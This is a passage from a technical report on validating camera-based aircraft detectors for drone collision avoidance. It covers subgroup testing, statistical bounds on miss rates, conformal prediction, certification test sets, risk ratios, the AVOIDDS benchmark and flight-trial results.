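A swap test can show whether a network misses aircraft because it relies on a shortcut or because they are hard to see. The developer cuts a distant aircraft out of one image, pastes it in front of both sky and woodland, and adjusts the brightness so that its contrast with its immediate surroundings stays the same. If detection still drops against woodland, the network is responding to the background. Pasting leaves faint edges that the network might respond to, so the test needs a control in which the aircraft is moved from one patch of sky to another.

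### Results by subgroup

The basic way to find bias is to record the conditions of every test image and report the results separately for each condition. Steininger, Widhalm and colleagues (2021) labelled images this way in *The Aircraft Context Dataset* to measure how conditions affect detectors of aircraft and drones. Gariel's team stored the intruder's callsign and distance, the time of day, and the position and orientation of the camera aircraft. They could look up the intruder's type from its callsign and add weather and background by hand.

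To test this, Gariel and colleagues took a standard detector already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on 724 images of aeroplanes. Its average precision on 379 test images was 79%. They then sorted the test images into four distance bands (0–375 m, 375–750 m, 750–1,115 m and 1,115–1,500 m) and found, as they had expected, that the detector did better at close range than at long range.

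A test this small can show that the bookkeeping works and reveal a strong trend, but it can't reveal much about combinations of band and background. The 379 images average about 95 per band, and dividing each of the four bands among five backgrounds would leave about 19 per combination, several of them perhaps from one encounter. The team's framework calls for test images from separate flights, but they report only that they split the labelled images in two, so the test images may closely resemble the training images. They presented the experiment as a demonstration and said that the detector was not meant for certification.

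Recent studies split results more finely, mostly for detectors of small drones, one kind of intruder a drone may meet. *SimD3* (2026) reports that fog and snow notably weakened detection in preliminary experiments, because edges blur and the target blends into its background. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) sorts recordings by season, weather and target size, with a separate class for targets smaller than 16 × 16 pixels.

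Size classes can also hide a weak condition. Targets of 3 × 3 and 15 × 15 pixels fall into the same smallest class, although the second covers 25 times the area. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) set out to treat targets under 10 pixels separately, but had too few of them and merged them with everything up to 50 pixels. It warns that averaging over the merged class hides effects specific to the tiniest targets, and calls its findings for small targets provisional. A drone may need to detect an aircraft 3.5 pixels wide, and the average for such a class would not show how well it does so.

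Finer groups contain fewer images each, and there are more of them to check. A program can search through them by finding the recorded condition that best separates hits from misses, splitting the images there, and repeating the search within each part until it reaches a group such as "helicopters beyond 1,500 m against woodland with the sun in front". But if a developer tests all 700 value pairs of the drone ODD at the 5% level, about 35 will look weak by chance. The developer therefore has to use new images to confirm any weakness the search finds.

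Searching by recorded conditions cannot find a cause that nobody recorded. To look for such causes, the developer can use a program to group the missed images by similarity, then have a person check what each group has in common. For example, a dozen misses in the same corner of the picture might point to a dirty lens.

A detector need not perform equally well in all conditions. Gariel and colleagues suggest setting maximum rates of misses and false alarms for particular situations, and accepting weaker results in rare, less dangerous ones. They reason that missing a distant aircraft in poor visibility may be tolerable, but missing a nearby one is not. Separate limits also prevent a developer from using thousands of easy sky images to offset poor results against terrain.

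### What saliency maps can add

Subgroup results show where a detector is weak, but not why. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the output, sometimes helps explain the weakness. Gariel's team mention LIME, a related technique that hides parts of an image and records how the output changes. If hiding the skyline removes the detection and hiding the aircraft does not, the network has learned to rely on the skyline instead of the aircraft.

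The maps can be too coarse for distant aircraft. The detector of Ghosh and colleagues produces one value for every 8 × 8 block of pixels, so a map drawn from its last layer cannot separate an aircraft 3.5 pixels wide from the sky around it. Maps can also look plausible but be wrong. One check is to replace the trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it depended on the edges in the image and not on anything the network had learned.

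Each map also covers only one image. Someone has to look at hundreds of them to notice a pattern, and people tend to find the pattern they expect. According to *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (2023), most remedies for shortcuts work only on false associations that the developer already knows about. Maps are most useful after a subgroup test or a swap test has given the developer a specific shortcut to look for.

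### Why a tracker cannot average the misses away

A tracker can bridge scattered misses but not a long run of them. A detection rate of 60% against terrain is compatible with either, as three invented detectors show:

| Misses against terrain | Images with a detection | Intruders missed in ten successive images |
|---|---|---|
| Every intruder missed in 40% of its images, at random | 60% | 0.01% |
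| 40% of intruders missed in 90% of their images, the rest in 6.7% | 60% | 14% |
| 40% of intruders missed in every image, the rest never | 60% | 40% |

Suppose the detector misses a particular intruder in a share *q* of images. If the misses are otherwise independent, the chance of missing that intruder ten times in a row is *q*<sup>10</sup>. The risk over all intruders is the average of *q*<sup>10</sup>, and a few intruders with a high *q* account for most of it. Thin training data lead to a high *q* for some intruders, because the resulting errors tend to persist from image to image.

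Real detections do cluster. Ghosh and colleagues found the aircraft in only 48% of all images, yet in 95% of encounters their system tracked it consistently for at least three seconds before it came within 2,000 feet (610 m). Three seconds is 30 images, and if detections had been scattered at random, the chance of 30 in a row would have been less than one in a billion. This clustering is mostly harmless because the detector misses an aircraft while it is far away and finds it reliably once it is closer.

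When missed detections cluster against one kind of background, the system can miss the same aircraft in many consecutive frames. An intruder on a collision course keeps a constant bearing, so it can stay in front of the same wooded hillside for much of its approach. It appears larger as it gets closer, but the detector may still find it too late for the drone to turn away. A tracker that tolerates longer gaps between detections would not help, because it needs a first detection before it can predict where the aircraft will be next. Developers should therefore also report, for each condition, the share of encounters in which the system had a confirmed track early enough to act.

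## How much a test result can prove

A detector that finds the intruder in all 300 test encounters may still miss some intruders in service, because those 300 are only a sample of what the drone will meet. Statistical methods can put an upper limit on the miss rate consistent with such a result. EASA asks developers to provide a limit of this kind, called a generalisation bound, and to check it on the test set.

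Aviation standards deliberately set no failure rates for software, but Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that a neural network can have a failure probability because chance affects which images it receives. A finished network always returns the same output for the same image, so its failure probability in operation is the total probability of the images it gets wrong. The same detector can therefore have different failure probabilities over desert and woodland.

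### The guarantee and its premises

The guarantee has this form, and it holds with confidence 1 − δ:

error in operation ≤ error in the test + ε

Here δ is the chance that the test happened to be unusually easy, and ε is a margin that shrinks as the test grows. For *n* independent samples, a general result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

With 300 encounters and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 7.1 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many encounters.

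Hoeffding's inequality works for any error rate, which makes it wasteful when the detector hardly ever fails. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

so 300 encounters without a miss support a miss rate below about 1%. A detector with a higher miss rate would get through the test without a miss less than 5% of the time. A single miss raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three misses raise it to 2.6%.

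Both formulas assume that the samples are drawn independently from the operating distribution, that the network is fixed, that the labels are correct and that nobody used the test set for tuning. Keeping the network fixed is the easiest condition to meet. The developer freezes the weights and tests the version that runs on the flight computer, but must test again after any retraining. Wrong labels are a bigger problem, because if nobody labelled an intruder, failing to detect it doesn't count as a miss. The first assumption is the hardest to meet with image data. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so they aren't independent, and nobody has good enough records of how often gliders and other non-cooperative aircraft appear to show that the samples match the operating distribution.

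### Frames and encounters

Suppose a developer films 50 encounters, takes 200 frames from each, and the detector finds the aircraft in all 10,000 frames. If every frame is treated as an independent sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 0.03%. But the 200 frames from each encounter show the same aircraft against much the same background. If the detector succeeds or fails on all of an encounter's frames together, the sample size is 50 and the limit is 5.8%, almost 200 times as high.

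The truth usually lies in between, and survey statisticians have a formula for it. With *m* frames per encounter and a correlation ρ between the results of frames in the same encounter, the effective sample size is

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.1 reduces the 10,000 frames to the equivalent of about 480 independent frames, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to about 100. The limits are then roughly 0.6% and 3%. The correlation can't be estimated from a test without misses, because there are no misses to check for clustering, so counting each encounter once is the safe choice.

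Even counting each encounter as an independent sample may overstate the evidence. Fifty passes by one hired helicopter on one afternoon share the same paint, sun and hillside. They provide plenty of evidence about that helicopter on that afternoon, but are close to a single sample as evidence about other helicopters.

In Pai's worked example, a camera on a taxiing airliner looks for no-entry signs, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. The system is allowed to miss a sign in at most two of every 10,000 taxi operations. If misses were independent, the network could miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet that target, so Pai sets the limit at 10%. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% confidence then takes 26,393 independent images.

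Pai acknowledges that successive video frames are not independent. The calculation assumes independence only to set the requirements, which developers then have to verify on realistic, correlated data. This verification is essential because a network could miss the same 10% of signs in every image and always detect the rest. It would meet the 10% requirement for single images but miss whole signs at 500 times the permitted rate of two in 10,000. Only a test that counts whole signs would expose this, and demonstrating the permitted rate that way takes about 15,000 independent signs without a miss.

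### A limit for every condition

An overall limit on the miss rate can hide poor performance in one condition, just as an average can, so the developer also needs a limit for each condition. This requires far more data. Five balloon encounters without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of 45%. Lowering the limit for balloons to 1% takes 300 balloon encounters without a miss. If balloons make up 1% of traffic, collecting that many would take about 30,000 ordinary encounters, so the developer has to stage them.

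In the drone ODD, background, sun and haze have five values each, which makes 125 combinations. Distance doesn't add to the number of encounters needed because an approaching intruder passes through the whole range. At 300 encounters per combination, the test needs 37,500 encounters. Each combination's limit would still have up to a 5% chance of being too low, so about six of the 125 could be too low. To be 95% confident in all 125 limits at once, the developer needs about 780 encounters per combination, or about 97,000 in total.

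| Claim, at 95% confidence | Encounters needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 1% overall | 300 |
| Below 1% in each of 125 combinations, taken singly | 37,500 |
| Below 1% in all 125 combinations at once | 97,000 |
| Miss rate below 0.01% overall | 30,000 |

Establishing a limit on the miss rate for every combination of conditions also does more than protect against bias. The developer no longer needs to know how common each combination is, because the overall miss rate can never exceed the rate in the worst one.

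An approach that needs less test data is to fit a curve relating the miss rate to variables such as contrast and size in pixels, so that results in one condition also count as evidence about similar ones. The limits on the miss rate then depend on the curve having the right shape. That assumption is reasonable between two measured levels of haze but doubtful between woodland and buildings, which differ in more than contrast.

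### Why the training images cannot supply the limit

Calculating a limit on the network's error from the training images would make a separate test unnecessary. But training fits the weights to those images, so a low error on them is expected. A valid limit must therefore account for every network that training could have produced.

The classic measure of that variety is the VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of examples that networks of a given design could fit whatever labels the examples carried. For a VC dimension *d* and *N* training images, EASA gives the margin as

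√((*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*)

A VC dimension of one million is modest for a network with several million weights. With that dimension and 3.3 million images, the size of Amazon's public collection, the margin is 76 percentage points, so even a perfect training result would prove almost nothing. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 124 billion independent images.

EASA accepts that error limits based on a network's complexity are often too loose for large networks. Compressing the network can tighten them, because a simpler network can fit fewer arbitrary labels, but for now EASA points developers to limits from a large test set. The developer fixes the network before running it on the test images, so the number of weights does not appear in the formula, and 300 encounters prove as much about a network with a billion weights as about one with a thousand.

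EASA (2026) invited comments until August on a revision of its guidance. According to Christensen and colleagues, the revision separates the limit a developer predicts in advance from the one verified afterwards, but theory is still too weak to predict that limit for large networks.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Ordinary sampling cannot practically prove a very low failure rate. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) studies a runway detector that may fail in no more than one in 10,000 landing approaches. Showing this directly would take 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. Xwing's own cargo airline made about 400 flights a week, so with one landing per flight the test would last 75 weeks. The team's actual test set had 3,488 images from nine flights. If each flight counts once, a perfect score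 would show only that the failure rate is no more than 28%.

Durand and colleagues therefore propose a statistical verifier, a program that chooses its test cases instead of drawing them at random. It treats the detector as a black box, so it works with a network of any size or design, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Engineers describe an approach by a few parameters and give each a probability distribution. The example has two, the distance to the runway (up to 4 nautical miles) and the angle of descent (usually close to 3 degrees).
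2. A simulator draws the runway for one combination of values, and the detector succeeds or fails.
3. The program fits a surrogate, a quick approximate formula that predicts the chance of failure for every other combination.
4. It picks the next combination where a result would improve the estimate most, such as near the boundary between success and failure, and repeats the process.
5. Finally, it multiplies the predicted chance of failure for each combination by the probability of that combination and adds up the results.

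The team deliberately stopped after 33 rounds, with an estimated failure probability of 0.58%, 58 times the permitted rate. They used this failure to show what a developer could do next. The developer could switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, or retrain it for the conditions in which it fails. The developer could also check the simulator's accuracy by flying the combinations that the program selected.

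The method saves so many tests because it assumes that similar conditions give similar results. Thirty-three images can't show a rate of one in 10,000 by themselves, so the surrogate must estimate the results for conditions between them. The assumption is plausible with two smooth parameters, but less so with the eight in the drone ODD, several of which are categories such as background. The output is also an estimate for simulated images, whereas the 300 real encounters gave an upper limit.

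The verifier still helps a drone developer find, with little effort, the conditions in which the detector performs poorly. It also keeps the record of those failures separate from the traffic figures. If nobody knows whether gliders make up 5% or 15% of encounters, the developer can repeat the final calculation with each figure without running the detector again.

### Conformal prediction

More recent work uses conformal prediction to attach a guarantee to each detection. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to two versions of the YOLO detector. It needs no retraining. The developer runs the finished detector on a separate set of labelled images, called the calibration set, and measures how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one on each side. The developer then sorts these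 errors to find how much to enlarge future boxes so that a chosen share of them contain the whole runway.

The team wanted the enlarged boxes to contain the whole runway in 70% of cases. They divided the permitted 30% of failures equally among the box's four sides, allowing 7.5% for each. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, a little better than promised, and the enlargement averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side. The original boxes had scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on the usual measure of overlap with the runway. On a stricter measure that also required the box to enclose the whole runway, the original boxes scored about 1 and the enlarged boxes scored between 53 and 57.

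A target of 70% is far below what a safety function needs. With the same division among four sides, a target of 99.9% would require at least 3,999 independent calibration images. With that minimum number, the largest error among them would determine the enlargement.

For a drone, the method would mainly help in estimating distance. If the box around an aircraft 3.5 pixels wide is two pixels too wide, the aircraft seems to be at 64% of its true distance, and a tracker given the likely error can allow for it. But the method does not protect against collision with an aircraft the network misses, because there is no box to enlarge.

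A developer could also use the same ranking idea to set the confidence threshold and so limit misses, though Zouzou and colleagues did not test this. For each of 299 calibration encounters, the developer would record the highest confidence the detector gave the intruder while there was still time to avoid it. If the threshold is set to the lowest of these values, the next intruder has at most a one in 300 chance of falling below it. That chance is an average over possible calibration sets, and the 95% limit for a particular set is again about 1%. One very faint intruder could also lower the threshold so far that birds and clouds set off constant false alarms.

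Both uses require the calibration encounters to resemble those in operation, as Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge for their guarantee. The guaranteed share is also only an average over all conditions.

### When operation differs from the test

If the test set differs from the drone's route only in its proportions of each condition, weighting the test results can correct the average, but it reduces the effective sample size. The earlier test set had 80% sky, 19% terrain and 1% glare, whereas the route had 60%, 30% and 10%. With weights *w*, the effective sample size is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², so 1,000 encounters in the test set's proportions are equivalent to about 520. Only ten of the 1,000 contain glare. Even if the detector missed none of those ten, its miss rate in glare could be as high as 26%, which would add 2.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate on this route.

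Weighting cannot help with a condition that the test left out, because there are no results to weight. Suppose paragliders make up 2% of the intruders on a route and none of the test encounters. Nothing in the test rules out that the detector misses all of them. If the share of untested encounters is *s* and the limit for the rest is *b*, the most that anyone can claim is a miss rate below

*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*

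With 10,000 perfect encounters, *b* is 0.03% and the total is 2.03%. Another million encounters without paragliders would lower the total only to 2.00%. To reduce it further, the developer has to film paragliders or keep the drone away from places where they fly.

Durand and colleagues could reduce this problem for runways by training on every airport their aircraft was due to use, which they call "healthy operational overfitting". A drone operator cannot list in advance the aircraft that will cross the drone's path, so the test has to include aircraft that were not in the training images.

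### Who holds the certification images

A certification dataset is a test set that developers never see, reserved for the final decision. Gariel's team would prefer an independent party to collect it. At a minimum, they want its images to come from separate flights, with a way to verify that none reached the training set. EASA requires that the test set share no data with the training and validation sets, and expects stricter independence for more critical functions. Ideally, the test images would be real, with synthetic ones added where appropriate, for example at the edge of the permitted conditions.

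Durand and colleagues describe how this could work inside a company. A certification team controls every data collection campaign, keeps part of the images and releases the rest to the developers. Engineers authorised by the FAA to check designs on its behalf could share the task. The developers hand over a finished network, and the team runs it and returns the results.

Keeping test images out of training doesn't make the two sets independent in every way that matters. Training and test images from one collection campaign share hired aircraft, season and labelling software. If the software leaves gliders unlabelled, it does so in both sets. An outside collector who hires different aircraft and labels the images by another method would be more likely to expose such a fault.

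Cameras differ in lens, resolution and noise, so images from one drone are poor evidence about another. This limits the value of a single set of test images that an aviation authority or test laboratory holds for all manufacturers. The laboratory could get more useful results by keeping a variety of aircraft and flying new encounters against each applicant's drone. That costs more per applicant, but nobody could have trained a network on those encounters.

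Any fixed test set proves less the more it is reused. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several networks on the same set can invalidate the guarantee unless someone carefully controls the reuse. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a network, each with a true miss rate of 1%, to a test of 300 encounters that allows no misses. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

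A holder who plans for 20 attempts can keep the overall risk of a lucky pass at 5% by only doubling the number of encounters in the test, from about 300 to about 600. This is true even if the developers change the network after every failure, provided that the holder tells them only that the network failed and stops at the first pass.

Telling developers which encounters the network missed weakens a test much more than telling them only whether it passed. They can fix those encounters and leave similar weaknesses untouched, and no simple correction accounts for this. Durand and colleagues would withhold the failed images but describe the general conditions of failure, such as long distance. This is a sensible compromise, since developers who hear only "failed" have little idea what to improve, but even a general description steers the next version towards the test. EASA warns that changing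 the data or the training after a test may require a new test set. A company should therefore plan for new test encounters each time it acts on such a description, and keep at least one test set that the developers have been told nothing about.

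## From missed detections to collision risk

Even a precisely measured miss rate counts every miss equally. Suppose two detectors are tested on 1,000 images, 800 with the intruder closer than 700 m and 200 with it between 700 and 2,000 m away. Detector A finds the intruder in 75% of images at any distance, and its misses are random. Detector B finds every intruder closer than 700 m and none beyond, so it scores 80%. If the aircraft close at 87 m/s, as in the earlier example, detector B first reports the intruder eight seconds before impact. Detector A will almost certainly have a track within a second of the intruder passing 2,000 m, about 22 seconds before impact. A drone that needs ten seconds to get out of the way would therefore have enough time with detector A but not with detector B, even though B scores higher.

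### The risk ratio

Engineers therefore judge the whole avoidance system, from camera to manoeuvre, by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of a near mid-air collision with the system / chance without it

A near mid-air collision usually means that two aircraft come within 500 feet (150 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically at the same moment. A ratio of 0 means that the system prevents every near collision, and a ratio of 1 means that near collisions are as frequent with the system as without it. The ratio can exceed 1, because a system can steer a drone into the path of an aircraft that would have passed safely.

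Analysts usually compute the risk ratio by simulating many encounters twice, once without the avoidance system and once with it. An encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close, supplies the speeds, headings and passing distance for each pair. Say 500 of 10,000 encounters end in a near collision without the system. With it, 60 of those 500 still do, and 15 encounters that would have been safe become near collisions. The risk ratio is (60 + 15)/500, or 0.15. Missed and late detections contribute to the 60, and false alarms to the 15.

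For comparison, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that TCAS, the system that large airliners must carry, cuts the risk of collision about eightfold (a risk ratio of about 0.125) when only one of the two aircraft has it. But TCAS, unlike a camera, gets an intruder's altitude and distance from the intruder's transponder, a radio that answers automatically when another aircraft queries it.

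A camera's field of view limits the risk ratio however good the detector is. Ellis and Borshchova (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative Approach for Determining DAA System Risk Ratio*, consider a hovering drone that intruders may approach from any direction. Even a perfect sensor with unlimited range would need to cover 324 of the 360 degrees to reach a ratio of 0.1. By the same reasoning, a hovering drone with the cameras of Kapoor and colleagues, which cover 220 degrees, could not get below 0.39. A faster drone meets more of its traffic ahead, so it can use a narrower view but needs a longer range.

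### How low the ratio has to be

The required ratio depends on the airspace. Ellis and Borshchova list limits from a risk assessment method drawn up by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The method sorts airspace into four classes by collision risk. The lowest class has no limit. The ratio must be at most 0.66 in the second class, 0.33 in the third and 0.1 in the highest. There are stricter alternatives of 0.5 for the second class and 0.3 for the third.

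The main industry standard for small drones is F3442-25, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), published by the standards body ASTM International. It covers drones up to 25 feet (8 m) across that fly slower than 100 knots and encounter crewed aircraft, including crop dusters and ultralights. It applies mostly below 1,200 feet, or below 400 to 500 feet in busier controlled airspace, by day and night. It excludes birds and does not yet set thresholds for collisions between drones. The public summary describes this scope but gives no threshold values.

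The standard also assumes that a drone encounters light crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. This condition is necessary because a risk ratio is only relative. If one airspace has ten times the traffic of another, a drone with a ratio of 0.3 in the busier airspace would have three times as many near collisions as a drone with no avoidance system in the quieter one.

The thresholds apply to any kind of sensor, so a developer could try to meet them with a learned detector without describing its training images. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) sets out the testing procedure. Developers first run flight tests to check their models of the system's parts, then use those models in many fast simulations, supplemented by further flights. They report the risk ratio and a second ratio for breaches of "well clear",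 a larger safety margin.

The required level of safety is still under discussion. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), a study that the FAA funded but has not yet endorsed, measured how well human pilots spot other aircraft. It used flights by 137 pilots and recorded where they looked with eye-tracking glasses. Less experienced pilots often searched only a narrow part of the view. The researchers recommend that drones be at least as safe as two crewed aircraft whose pilots must spot each other without electronic help. ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), a work plan opened that July, includes a review of this research and possible changes to the thresholds.

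### AVOIDDS: image scores against near collisions

With AVOIDDS, the 2023 benchmark by Smyers and colleagues, researchers can compare a detector's image scores with its collision results. The benchmark's 72,000 simulated images vary in aircraft type, cloud, region, time of day (8 am to 5 pm), the intruder's distance and position in the picture, and the pitch and roll of the camera aircraft. The main detector, a version of YOLO with 11.2 million weights, found 90.7% of the aircraft in the test images, and 99.7% of its detections were correct. Its average precision fell from 0.979 within 150 m to 0.942 between 150 and 500 m, and to 0.714 beyond 500 m.

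The team then put the detector in a simulated aircraft and flew 8,640 encounters, 30 for each of 288 combinations of cloud, region, aircraft type and time of day. At every step, the simulator drew the view from the camera and the detector searched it. If the detector found the intruder, a controller chose whether to climb, descend or carry on. The team repeated the test with the detector trained only on images from around Palo Alto.

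| Condition | Average precision, main detector | Near collisions, main detector | Average precision, Palo Alto detector | Near collisions, Palo Alto detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.866 | 14.3% | 0.764 | 16.5% |
| Clear | 0.856 | 15.8% | 0.687 | 18.8% |
| High cirrus | 0.900 | 13.4% | 0.827 | 15.3% |
| Scattered cloud | 0.887 | 14.2% | 0.841 | 15.7% |
| Broken cloud | 0.888 | 14.6% | 0.826 | 15.6% |
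| Overcast | 0.882 | 13.8% | 0.747 | 16.3% |
| Stratus | 0.783 | 14.2% | 0.684 | 17.4% |
| Palo Alto | 0.900 | 14.4% | 0.865 | 16.0% |
| Boston | 0.885 | 14.7% | 0.722 | 16.3% |
| Oshkosh | 0.813 | 14.0% | 0.772 | 15.7% |
| Reno | 0.865 | 14.1% | 0.719 | 18.0% |
| Cessna Skyhawk | 0.750 | 15.7% | 0.643 | 17.9% |
| King Air C90 | 0.852 | 13.2% | 0.761 | 16.4% |
| Boeing 737 | 0.983 | 14.1% | 0.891 | 15.2% |
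| Morning | 0.872 | 14.0% | 0.785 | 17.8% |
| Midday | 0.866 | 14.0% | 0.799 | 14.8% |
| Afternoon | 0.878 | 14.4% | 0.831 | 15.3% |
| Late afternoon | 0.846 | 14.9% | 0.657 | 18.1% |

Every encounter would have ended in a near collision without avoidance, so these percentages are also risk ratios, 0.143 for the main detector and 0.165 for the other. The difference between the detectors is too large to be chance, but differences of about one percentage point between cloud types or regions could be, because each cloud type had 1,440 encounters, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points.

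Scores on the test images were only loosely related to near collisions. The main detector's precision was by far the lowest in stratus cloud, but its near-collision rate there was average. The Palo Alto detector found more of the aircraft in the test images than the main detector did (92.8% against 90.7%), but it also raised many more false alarms and had more near collisions.

One likely reason is that the test images and the encounters cover different distances. In the encounters, the aircraft start roughly 4 to 5.6 km apart and fly nearly head-on at 60 to 70 m/s each, so they are 1 km apart about eight seconds before their closest approach. For the two smaller aircraft, the formula used to set distances in the images places only about 4% of the images beyond 1 km. The average image score therefore depends mostly on distances that occur only in the last few seconds before the closest approach.

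The system's main weakness may not have been detection. The controller issued advice in 28% of time steps when the intruder was a 737 and in 12% when it was a Skyhawk, presumably because the detector saw the airliner for longer, but the near-collision rates differed by only 1.6 percentage points. Some of the remaining near collisions may come from the controller or the camera's field of view. Running the same encounters with a perfect detector would show how many.

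The ratio of 0.143 does not apply to a small drone. Both simulated aircraft flew in straight lines at the speed of a light aeroplane. Once the detector found the intruder, the simulator gave the controller its true position, so the simulation did not test distance estimation from camera images. The altitudes differed by at most 30 m, which keeps an intruder 1 km away within 1.7 degrees of the horizontal, so the encounters hardly tested detection of aircraft far below the horizon. No encounter was safe to begin with, so the simulation could not show whether false alarms would turn safe encounters into near collisions.

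The more recent simulations by Kapoor and colleagues, described earlier, fill one of these gaps by including intruders below the horizon. In most encounters with those intruders, the two aircraft came too close.

### Training against the errors that matter

Training can take into account that some errors are more dangerous than others. Ordinary training penalises an error in the estimated position according to its size alone. But if an intruder is slightly above the drone and the system places it slightly below, the drone may climb into it. Placing the intruder too high by the same amount would only make the drone descend sooner.

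Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, developed a way to include this difference in training. They replace the detector with a simple model that makes random errors, then simulate what the controller does next. This gives a risk ρ(*s*, *ε*) for making error *ε* in situation *s*. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how cautious the calculation is: at 0 it averages over all possible outcomes, and at 1 it considers only the worst. The training program then minimises

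*L* + λρ(*s*, *ε*)

where *L* is the ordinary penalty and λ sets the weight of the risk. The network still makes errors, but training pushes them towards the less harmful kind.

The same calculation shows where extra training images are most useful. Each situation gets the weight

*w*(*s*) = max<sub>*ε*</sub> ρ(*s*, *ε*) − ρ(*s*, 0)

which is the risk after the worst possible error minus the risk after none. An intruder one second from impact gets little weight, because by then even a perfect detection would not help. An intruder several kilometres away also gets little weight if the detector will have many more chances to find it. The weight is greatest in between, where detecting the intruder decides the outcome.

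Corso and colleagues first tried both ideas on a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep upright using camera images, in trials of at most 500 time steps. With 10,000 training images, adding the risk term raised the average time before failure from 234 steps to 492. With only 50 images, the controller averaged 152 steps when the images were spread evenly over all situations, and lasted the full 500 in every trial when they were chosen by risk. In simulated aircraft encounters, the approach reduced collision risk by up to 37% compared with ordinary training. A reduction of that size would lower a risk ratio of 0.30 to 0.19.

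A developer needs to give a written reason for using training images whose proportions differ from those in flight, and these weights could provide one. However, the weights depend on the controller, so a change to the avoidance manoeuvre could make the chosen images less suitable. Any mistake in the simulation also affects the weights. For example, if the developer leaves wildfire smoke out of the simulated situations, it will get no weight.

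*Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) works in the opposite direction, from an acceptable collision risk back to the performance that a detector needs. For aircraft, it describes the detector by a chance of detection that falls in a straight line with distance *r*,

*P* = *y*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *r*/*x*<sub>0</sub>)

within a limited range of distances. A program then searches for values of *x*<sub>0</sub> and *y*<sub>0</sub> that keep the number of near collisions acceptable. The researchers checked these simplified detectors against the networks of Corso and colleagues. The simplified versions had more near collisions than the real networks, which errs on the safe side, but preserved the trends in safety. A drone developer could use such a result to set a minimum detection rate for each distance instead of a single average.

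### What flight trials measured

A simulation needs realistic detection ranges, and the best independent figures for a commercial camera system come from the Canadian trials by Ellis and Jennings. They tested a Casia X running software from May 2022, with two lenses that together covered 144 degrees. The intruders were a Bell 206 helicopter and a Harvard, a single-engine training aircraft.

The camera missed 2 of 59 intruders above the horizon and all 18 below it. These misses add up to 20, but the published total is 22. The camera raised no false alarms, and Ellis and Jennings suspect that the makers tuned it to avoid them, accepting lower sensitivity to aircraft against the ground. The manufacturer replied that software from November 2023 was significantly better at finding such aircraft, but gave no figures.

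These counts set a minimum for the risk ratio. If 30% of intruders appear below the horizon, the same share that appeared against terrain in the earlier example, the camera misses all of those and 3.4% of the rest, or 32% altogether. The risk ratio would then be about 0.32 even if the drone avoided every aircraft the camera detected. If all the traffic on a route appeared above the horizon, the minimum would be 0.034.

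| | Camera | EchoFlight radar |
|---|---|---|
| Missed above the horizon | 2 of 59 | 9 of 35 |
| Missed below the horizon | 18 of 18 | 1 of 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 2,812 |
| Average range at first detection | 1,103 m | 1,990 m |
| Standard deviation of that range | 456 m | 1,019 m |
| Average time before closest approach | 22 s | 43 s |
| Average distance error | 144 m too far | 5 m too near |
| Standard deviation of horizontal direction error | 0.6° | 8.9° |

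The radar detected aircraft against the ground as readily as against the sky, but it produced so many false alarms that the real detections were hard to pick out. This was partly because of its settings, which its maker said were unsuitable for this use. The trial team had deliberately accepted false alarms to avoid losing real detections. The second radar had connection and configuration problems, and its manufacturer asked for its results to be left out of the public report.

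The spread matters more for the risk ratio than the averages. First detection came at 22 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 14 seconds, so some detections came too late for any manoeuvre. At a closing speed of 85 m/s, a detection at 1,100 m leaves 13 seconds, and Ellis and Jennings doubt that this is always enough even for an automatic system. The camera also tended to overestimate the helicopter's distance by about 180 m, an error that would make a drone turn late. This may have happened because the camera sometimes misclassified the helicopter as a small aeroplane.

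Dolph and colleagues used a small drone, an 11 kg multirotor with an 8-megapixel camera. They analysed ten encounters flown over two days in October 2018 at an airfield in Virginia, five with a Cirrus SR22 light aeroplane and five with a fixed-wing drone. They detected the other aircraft with hand-written image filters rather than a neural network, so the results are evidence of what the optics allow, not of anything about training images.

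The team calculated that the drone, flying at 10 m/s, needed 30 seconds to get 300 m clear of an intruder's path. The software therefore had to be tracking the SR22 by the time it was 1,890 m away, and the slower drone by 840 m. It did so in nine of the ten encounters. However, it ran on a powerful computer after the flights, and the team estimated that a live version would take six seconds to confirm a track and six more to choose a manoeuvre.

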